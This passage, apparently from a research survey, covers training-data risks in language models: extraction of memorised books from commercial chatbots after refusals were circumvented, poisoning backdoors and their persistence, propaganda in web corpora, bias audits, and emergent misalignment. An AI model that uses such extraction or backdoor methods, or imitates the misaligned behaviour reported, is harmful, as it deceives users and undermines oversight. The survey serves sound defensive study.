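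A tester can extract more memorised text from the same model by using a longer prefix. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after 450 tokens. The Hubble biographies show a similar effect for personal information. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model almost always picked the right missing detail from a list if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse if it contained only the name. The model could reproduce email addresses from every kind of prompt, but it could reproduce a person's random ID number after the full preceding biography and never from the name alone.

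Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. With many versions, the larger of these models answered better from the name alone than the model trained on exact copies. A rumour that many newspapers retell in their own words is closer to this case. A model could learn the rumour well without memorising any one article, and a test for verbatim text would not detect it.

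### Extracting books from commercial systems

Most of these tests use open models, which the tester fully controls. Commercial chatbots have training and filters meant to stop them reciting protected text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could extract whole books despite these safeguards.

The researchers first gave a system the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had got around their refusals. If the reply roughly matched the book, the researchers kept asking for more without supplying any further text. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

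| System | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States, and two novels in the public domain there. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems' training cutoffs, and none could continue it.

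Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers had mainly chosen books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily, so the results provide little evidence about obscure texts. They also can't be used to rank the four systems, because the settings differed between them.

Ahmed and colleagues call their figures a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised. They usually ran the procedure once per book, from the beginning, and the output often drifted from the real text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. When they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. Their count also leaves out short matches and passages in the wrong order.

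The experiments date from August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four. The percentages don't apply to the newer models, which may have different training data and filters. A provider that wants to show that its current model no longer reproduces books would have to repeat the test, preferably starting from several points in each book.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

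Suppose an auditor asks a model about Velden 100 times and never sees the accusation. If the model made the accusation in 1% of its answers, this would still happen 37% of the time. Even at a rate of 3%, it would happen in about one in 20 audits, since $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.05.

Some memorised text is too improbable to extract by sampling, even with many tries. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability Llama 3.1 70B assigns to each stretch of *The Da Vinci Code*, with a newer novel by the same author as a control. Stretches covering 68.5% of the book were more probable than any text in the control that the model could not have seen before, which is evidence of memorisation. But only 12.3% of the book has a 95% chance of coming out verbatim within 100,000 tries. The least probable of the memorised stretches would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries, or nearly seven times the age of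 the universe at a thousand tries a second.

Text that one prompt fails to extract may be easy to extract with a longer prefix, as it was with GPT-Neo, or after fine-tuning. Cooper recounts an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT led it to produce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Models that have been through unlearning can leak text in similar ways. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text, and a refusal is weaker still, because it shows only that the model declined to produce the text.

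A failed extraction does not show that the text was missing from the training data, since models don't memorise everything in it. An auditor who finds nothing should report the prompts, the number of tries and, if available, the token probabilities.

### Deduplication and differential privacy

Repetition drives memorisation, so one precaution is deduplication, which removes repeated text before training. A program finds passages that occur more than once, for example with a suffix array, and keeps one copy of each. Searching hundreds of gigabytes for repeats takes considerable computation, but the developer does it only once and can then train as usual.

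In the Hubble results for the larger model, going from 16 copies to one lowers the detection score from 0.897 to 0.538, which gives an idea of how much deduplication helps. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduce passages with only a few copies, which agrees with an earlier study by Lee and colleagues that tested deduplication directly. Models still reproduced some of those passages, so deduplication reduces leaks but doesn't rule them out. A program that looks for exact repeats will also keep ten newspaper articles that make the same accusation in different words.

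Differential privacy changes the training itself. It limits how much any one training example can affect the result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let $A$ be the training procedure. For every set of possible outcomes $S$, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. To limit how much any single document can change the model, the usual method computes the gradient for each example separately, shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total before updating the weights.

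Suppose a model trained without any article about Velden would call her a thief with probability 0.1%, and a developer trains with $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$. Adding one article that accuses her can raise that probability to at most $0.1\% \times e^2$, or about 0.7%. This limit is mathematically guaranteed for every prompt, including ones no auditor has tried.

Each additional article multiplies the limit by another $e^2$, so the guarantee weakens quickly. Two articles raise the limit to about 5.5% and three to about 40%. With four, it exceeds 100% and is no longer informative. Carlini and colleagues therefore call differential privacy ineffective against heavily duplicated text, so it makes sense to deduplicate first.

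The noise that hides one person's article also makes the model learn less precisely from everything else. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues wrote that training with this noise was expensive, converged slowly and generally produced worse models, and that developers rarely used it.

A developer could strengthen the guarantee by treating all documents about one person as a single example. But that requires knowing which documents are about whom, and OpenAI told the Irish regulator that it had no index of its training data by individual.

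## Estimating and reducing exposure to injected content

Most of the sensitive text in web corpora ended up there by accident, but people can also plant documents on the web to change the behaviour of models trained on them. Researchers call these poisoned documents. A corpus builder, who collects and filters the text for pretraining, can't stop people from publishing them. The builder can estimate how much planted text would get into the corpus and how it would affect the model, and choose defences accordingly.

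### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, which made large models seem harder to poison. If an attacker needs 0.1% of the data, poisoning a model trained on a trillion tokens takes a billion tokens of planted text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on this share.

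They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

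The poisoned documents taught a simple backdoor, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase and writes normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of tokens that seem equally likely at each step. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but the backdoor failed with 100.

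The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model, 250 of them made up

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20 \times 13\text{ billion}} = \frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of the training data. For the 600-million-weight model, the same documents made up 0.0035%, a share more than 20 times as large, and had about the same effect.

This seems to conflict with the Hubble experiments, in which the same number of copies had a weaker effect in a larger corpus. The results may differ because ordinary text does little to weaken the backdoor, since the trigger never appears in it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution.

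They saw the same pattern when they resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether the poisoned share was 0.1% or 5%. This also held in fine-tuning when they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The backdoor slowly faded when the researchers kept training the language-switching models on clean text alone. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but three runs were too few for them to conclude what makes a backdoor last. They tested only simple behaviours and didn't put their pretrained models through post-training, the later stages that turn such models into chatbots. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could change what a finished chatbot tells people about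 a war or a politician.

### How much planted text gets into a corpus

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, but text planted on the web gets there only if a crawler collects it and it passes several filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate how often this would happen, using a method they call HALFLIFE. They studied text that outsiders add to web pages through comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted test comments into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, then ran those copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

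The estimate multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text has passed the stage before:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page kept})$$

1. Of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, 3.4% had comments.
2. A program reduced each page to plain text, dropping menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.
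3. Three filters then removed most of the pages. Rules about such things as length and repetition let through 28.8%, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of the rest. Together they kept 5.5%.

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. If someone targeted 100,000 pages at random, the planted text would enter the corpus from about 130 of them. If they targeted only pages with comments, about 4% of their comments would get in.

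Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. But pages with planted comments would reach that share only if someone commented on every page that allowed it. The comments' share of the tokens would be much lower, because the test comments averaged 37.5 words and the rest of each page was ordinary text. For the same reason, 250 planted comments are not equivalent to the 250 long documents in the backdoor experiment.

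The first factor is probably too high, because only 23% of the pages with comments in a separate count let people post without an account, and many sites have spam protection that a stored copy doesn't show. If account requirements stopped every planted comment, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Developers with other crawlers and filters would get different numbers.

The filters did not seem to detect the planted text. Pages with planted comments survived curation about as often (5.5%) as pages with their original comments (7.2%). Graf and colleagues also had a model reword the comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but this didn't significantly improve survival. The filters evaluate whole pages, so the text around a comment may affect survival more than the comment itself.

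The way a website loads its text can reduce the second factor to zero. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text ads, because browsers load the ads with scripts that the crawler doesn't run. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab checked archived copies of articles from Glassbridge, a group of websites that spread Chinese state media. The copies were empty because the articles loaded through scripts. Press releases on the same sites didn't depend on scripts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce one of them almost word for word.

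Each defence lowers a different factor:

| Factor | Estimate | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | Site owners require accounts, limit the rate of posting or moderate comments |
| Comment extracted | 71.9% | Comment-aware extraction, which drops comments or filters them separately |
| Page kept | 5.5% | Provenance rules, which block or downgrade risky sources; comparison of successive crawls, which flags pages with new comments |

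Because the factors multiply, cutting any one of them by 95% cuts the total by 95%, to about 0.007%. The corpus builder can therefore lower whichever factor is easiest. The builder controls the last two but relies on site owners for the first. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could make a large difference.

### What planted opinions do to a model

Graf and colleagues also measured how planted text affects models trained on it. They wrote short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and mixed them into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to pairs of sentences that differed only in having the company names swapped. A 1.3-billion-weight model trained without planted text assigned the higher probability to the sentence favouring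 the planted company 52.5% of the time. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, this rose to 71.5%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chats and safety examples, a step called instruction tuning. The table shows the shift towards the favoured company in percentage points, compared with a clean model at the same stage.

| Weights | Before instruction tuning | After |
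|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The remaining 2.6 points may be partly chance. Each pair of companies had only 20 test items, and a tenth as much planted text produced a slightly larger shift of 3.3 points. When the planted text was plain prose without question-and-answer labels, which is the format closest to ordinary propaganda, the shift at 1.3 billion weights was −0.3 points.

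A planted share of 0.1% is also more than most campaigns could achieve. At the lowest dose, 0.001%, the 1.3-billion-weight model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, close to the 420,000 in the backdoor experiment. This dose shifted the preference by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it.

A similar amount of planted text reliably installed a backdoor in one study and had almost no lasting effect on a preference in the other. These results don't conflict, because Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor before any post-training, and a triggered behaviour probably survives post-training better than a general preference does. Post-training examples are unlikely to contain the trigger, whereas instruction tuning changes the ordinary answers that a general preference affects.

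*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights, then post-trained them. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived even when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the pretraining data. But a trigger doesn't guarantee survival. A backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests did not last even at 0.1%, perhaps because safety training covers those same requests. Planted preferences did survive at 0.1% in these models, so it is uncertain whether they always fade in larger ones.

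Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training and affect a model working as an agent, while ordinary capability tests show no sign of it.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence training data is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites the American Sunlight Project, a research group, for an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* counts 5,089,708 articles by 8 August 2025, and ISD's *Link by link* puts the total at more than 5.8 million across 87 sites.

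The network was still active in February 2026, when more than twenty of its sites carried an unsupported story about a phone call between the Ukrainian president and the Belgian prime minister. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the story appeared in several languages, so exact deduplication would not catch every copy.

Far fewer articles have reached Common Crawl. DFRLab's audit found 37 from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single crawl covers about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in the same crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. This share matters less for a subject that few other sites cover, because a few articles could be most of what a model learns about it.

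DFRLab predicts that this material will almost certainly skew future models, citing the finding about 250 documents. The prediction goes further than that evidence, which concerned only a simple backdoor. DFRLab also couldn't test whether a model had memorised Pravda articles, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its material.

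DFRLab did test older propaganda on that model. When given the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost verbatim. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or each article may have appeared too few times for the model to memorise it.

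In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe filtering such material out of the training corpus for an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, built for 34 European languages. They believe they were the first to do this kind of filtering. They first blocked a list of websites, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used a program to sort that text into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

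Their reason for treating Russian differently was that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison, so most Russian web text on the subject gives only the state's view. But a topic filter also deletes the exceptions, such as articles by Russian journalists in exile. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, and that the model may still produce propaganda. They haven't tested it for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filtering worked. (Developers face a similar trade-off when they use topic filters against dangerous knowledge.)

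A list of blocked websites also misses claims that have spread elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Some of those pages may only mention the network or dispute its claims, but a corpus builder who accepts all of Wikipedia as trusted could still let in some of the claims the list was meant to block. Much of the network's material comes from Russian state media, so the builder has to block the original publishers too.

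### Training or live search?

Chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, but sources disagree on whether they learned them in training or found them through web search. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The Decoder reports that the test used 15 false stories. Meduza's article is titled *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data", which is what a chatbot fetches while answering.

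*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each country. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Only very specific prompts that matched Pravda stories produced these citations. The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable coverage. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

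The test is good evidence that the chatbots rarely repeated such claims on widely covered subjects. It is weaker evidence about training, because a citation shows only what a chatbot found through search, and a model can repeat something it learned in training without citing anything. The test was also small and entirely in English.

Chatbots do much worse when every question concerns a data void. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such questions. Both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. When Mistral repeated such a claim, it presented it as true 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. The 70% figure is consistent with the earlier 5% because GDI chose subjects that mainstream news had not covered.

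One question was about a Russian claim from July 2026 to have captured a Ukrainian village. Mistral repeated the claim as fact in an answer that referred to August 2026. It almost certainly found the claim through search, because training a new model on the July reports would have taken longer. GDI also had Claude answer 34 questions with 191 known propaganda sites excluded from its search. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the exclusion list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13), and the sample was too small to show an effect.

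Models can also produce propaganda from their weights alone. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, used prompts in Ukrainian, Russian and English to test four open-weight models on ten contested Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine. They tested Google's Gemma 3 and three versions that other groups had fine-tuned for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. A Ukrainian-oriented model resisted the narratives least when the questions were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected them most strongly. The composition of the training data, the language and the format of the prompt mattered more than a model's intended country. The study shows that training can affect such answers, but it doesn't connect them to the Pravda network.

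The documented cases mostly point to search, and nobody has yet shown that Pravda articles in training data changed a chatbot's answers. Lawfare's view that both data voids and deliberate manipulation are at work may still be right. To test whether the training data has an effect, a developer could turn off search and ask the chatbot about claims that the network published before the model's training cutoff. A better test would compare two small models, one trained with the Pravda articles and one without. Until then, blocking the network's sites is an easy precaution for a corpus builder, but it won't change what a chatbot finds through live search.

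### Choosing a defence

Comment-aware extraction looks like the best first step against planted comments, because it doesn't depend on what a comment says or on knowing who planted it. But it can also remove useful discussion, such as a reader's correction below an article, so filtering comments separately may be better than deleting them all. Graf and colleagues propose this defence but haven't tested how well it works.

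Provenance rules work better against propaganda networks that run their own websites, because one entry on a list removes an entire site, but someone has to identify the site first and keep the list up to date. The rules do little against planted comments, which appear on ordinary websites that the builder would otherwise trust.

Rephrasing training text is useful mainly against triggers, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning of a text, including any false claims. Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before training to improve its quality, and Graf and colleagues tested how much planted text survives this. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. In text meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful content survived in 70%. Claims that one company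 was better than another survived in 65.3%.

A rewriting model can also be instructed to remove harmful content. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on four models, using fine-tuning data poisoned with five kinds of backdoor. Their method finds harmless examples similar to each training example and gives them to the rewriting model as a guide. Without a defence, the triggers produced harmful answers 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting without the harmless examples reduced this to 40.2%, and rewriting with them reduced it to 30.7%.

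The best defence that Halloran and Bhatt applied after training was CleanGen, which screens out suspicious tokens while the model writes. It reduced the average attack success rate to 49.0%. In a timing test, training and answering together took about seven times as long with CleanGen, while rewriting with harmless examples added 38.5%. These figures come from small fine-tuning datasets, and rewriting a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens would take far more computation. An attack success rate of 30.7% also still leaves a dangerous backdoor.

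Finding a backdoor in a trained model is harder when the trigger is unknown. Zhang and colleagues found that models with the gibberish backdoor produced output indistinguishable from that of clean models when the trigger was absent. Guessing a phrase close to the trigger may not help either, because the models Souly and colleagues tested mostly behaved normally when given similar phrases.

An investigator with access to the weights can examine the activations instead, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns to distinguish normal activations from those that accompany bad behaviour. Halloran and Bhatt describe an early study in which probes showed promise, and a later one that found them brittle and heavily dependent on how much poisoned data the model was trained on. A probe's failure to detect a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

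Tracing the training data can help where probes fail. If an investigator finds one poisoned document and its trigger is a rare string, searching the indexed corpus for that string will find every other document that contains it. The investigator can test the trigger on the current model and remove the documents before training the next model. Further training on clean text may weaken the backdoor, but the investigator should keep testing the trigger, since nobody can yet predict how long a backdoor will last.

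## Handling prejudice, toxic text and bad behaviour learned from data

A developer can delete the articles that call Marta Velden a thief, or every document that contains a known trigger. Contempt for a group, abusive language and a readiness to deceive are harder to remove, because a model learns them from small cues across many texts. Filtering by topic doesn't work well, because a prejudiced text may never name the group it insults. The developer has to measure these tendencies in the model's behaviour, then change the mix of training data or how the model learns from it.

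### Testing for prejudice

Psychologists measure unspoken associations by timing people as they sort words and names into categories. If someone sorts faster when a pairing fits a stereotype, that suggests the person holds the association. A model has no comparable reaction time, so early tests compared its embeddings instead. For a name $w$, a set $A$ of pleasant words and a set $B$ of unpleasant words, the score is

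$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If names common in one ethnic group score higher on average than names common in another, the embeddings carry a prejudice. But this test requires access to the weights. It also examines only the model's input, so it may not predict what a chatbot writes.

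*Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the test into a prompt. The tester gives the chatbot two names and a list of words, and asks it to write one name beside each word. Suppose the list has eight career words and eight family words, and the chatbot writes "Ben" beside seven career words and two family words, and "Julia" beside the rest. Career words then make up 7/9 of Ben's list, and family words make up 6/7 of Julia's. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives a score of 0.63, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete split along the stereotype.

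The researchers ran this test on eight models trained to avoid offensive answers, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models showed stereotyped associations in most of these areas, although they did well when asked about prejudice directly. They also made biased choices when asked to assign people to roles.

Language models can show prejudice against speakers of a dialect even when race isn't mentioned. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models statements in African American English and standard American English and asked what the speaker was like. The adjectives the models chose for speakers of African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments with people. When asked directly about African Americans, the models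 chose much more positive adjectives.

The prejudice also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Training on human preferences had improved what the models wrote about African Americans but not the models' responses to the dialect.

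Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these percentages don't describe the models of late 2026. Auditors can still reuse the designs, which compare a model's responses to two prompts that differ only in the name or dialect. A clean result on direct questions is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, since the older models passed those too.

A small amount of data can create this kind of prejudice. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on 4,000 ordinary instructions, plus some prompts in African American English paired with stereotyped, toxic replies. When these pairs made up 1% of the data, or about 40 examples, the 1-billion-weight model's replies to prompts in the dialect became markedly more toxic, while its replies to the same prompts in standard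 English changed comparatively little. An audit using only standard English prompts would have missed most of the effect.

### What happens when developers remove toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested whether training a model on less abuse makes it less abusive. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on web text after removing documents that scored above various toxicity thresholds. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity.

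Filtering out toxic text also made the models worse at most kinds of question answering. Removing the most toxic 39% of the text lowered the average result by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may be the cause, but that can't be the whole explanation, because removing the 54% of text with the lowest quality scores raised the average by 0.7%.

Toxic text in pretraining can make it easier to reduce a model's toxicity afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of cleaned web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts ranging from 0% to 25% of the total. Of the methods they then tried for reducing toxicity, steering worked best. It finds a direction in the activations that separates toxic from harmless text, and shifts the activations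 away from it while the model writes.

The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
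| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's, so the last row overstates the 4chan model's advantage. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, because they did about the same damage. Their toxicity scores were 8.2 and 19.8, respectively. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

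The proposed explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If toxicity is rare in training, its direction may lie close to that of, say, informal speech, and steering away from one would damage the other. More toxic text should give toxicity a clearer direction of its own.

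They tested this directly only in a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. As they added data about a rare feature, its entanglement fell towards the average. In the larger models, they instead measured how well probes could tell toxic from harmless text. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 4chan data. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that lower entanglement caused the better steering.

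Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also found that a model can be shielded too much from harmful text. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of a corpus and gave them standard safety training, after which nearly all the models refused harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, which often weakens the effect of safety training, and measured how many harmful requests succeeded.

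The success rate of the requests was 38.8% with the raw corpus and 43.8% with only the text that a classifier had rated completely safe. Adding the less safe text back in rewritten form, with explanations of why it was harmful, reduced it to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests reduced it to 25.1%, and adding articles about why such requests are wrong reduced it to 20.0%.

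The strict filter also removed text that was only mildly sensitive, so the model may have suffered from a narrower view of the world, not specifically from the lack of toxic examples. All three studies also used small models. Even so, they agree well enough that a developer shouldn't delete all toxic text by default. The right amount to keep has to come from experiments that include post-training. (Filtering out dangerous facts is a different matter, because a model doesn't need to know a laboratory protocol in order to refuse to provide one.)

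### Stories about AI

A chatbot's training data contains a lot of text about AI systems, including film plots about murderous computers and research papers about deception. A model that has learned to write as an AI assistant may therefore behave the way those texts portray AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on four mixes of data.

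The researchers trained the baseline model on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For the second model, they used a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added invented articles, papers and stories, about 1% of the tokens, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in situations where bad behaviour would have been useful to them.

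Each test question described such a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents covered the same scenarios. It wrote another 1,503 from a textbook, about scenarios that no training documents covered. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action when told that it was an AI.

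| Data about AI | Article questions, before post-training | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing the existing text. It also helped on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers to particular scenarios. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could use the method on an existing model.

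Surprisingly, the model with added bad examples (third row) behaved better after post-training than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in post-training, as with the 4chan data. But when they added the bad examples only near the end, the model stayed worse than the baseline after post-training, at about 47%. A developer therefore can't assume that bad examples are harmless or useful without testing when and how they enter training.

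The main objection is that a model can learn that an AI is expected to choose the obedient answer from two written options without becoming any safer when it runs programs over many hours. The textbook questions covered the same kinds of risk in the same format, so they don't rule this out. Rewritten novels with kind AI companions had much less effect than documents about high-stakes choices, which also suggests the benefit is narrow.

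The researchers acknowledge that they trained each mix only once, and that their post-training was simpler than what leading developers use and wasn't aimed at the risks they tested. Adding good examples lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. It also gave no protection when they later fine-tuned the models on bad advice.

### When narrow fine-tuning changes general behaviour

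That last failure is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and wrote about taking over the world.

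Two controls support the idea that the apparent intent behind the code matters. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't change in this way. Models trained on the same insecure answers also didn't change on the original tests if the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts and confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights.

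Smaller models are vulnerable too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that a 32-billion-weight programming model was among those most affected in the original study. Other data can have stronger effects than code. Tice and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in all their 6.9-billion-weight models with bad medical, financial or sports advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-weight Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

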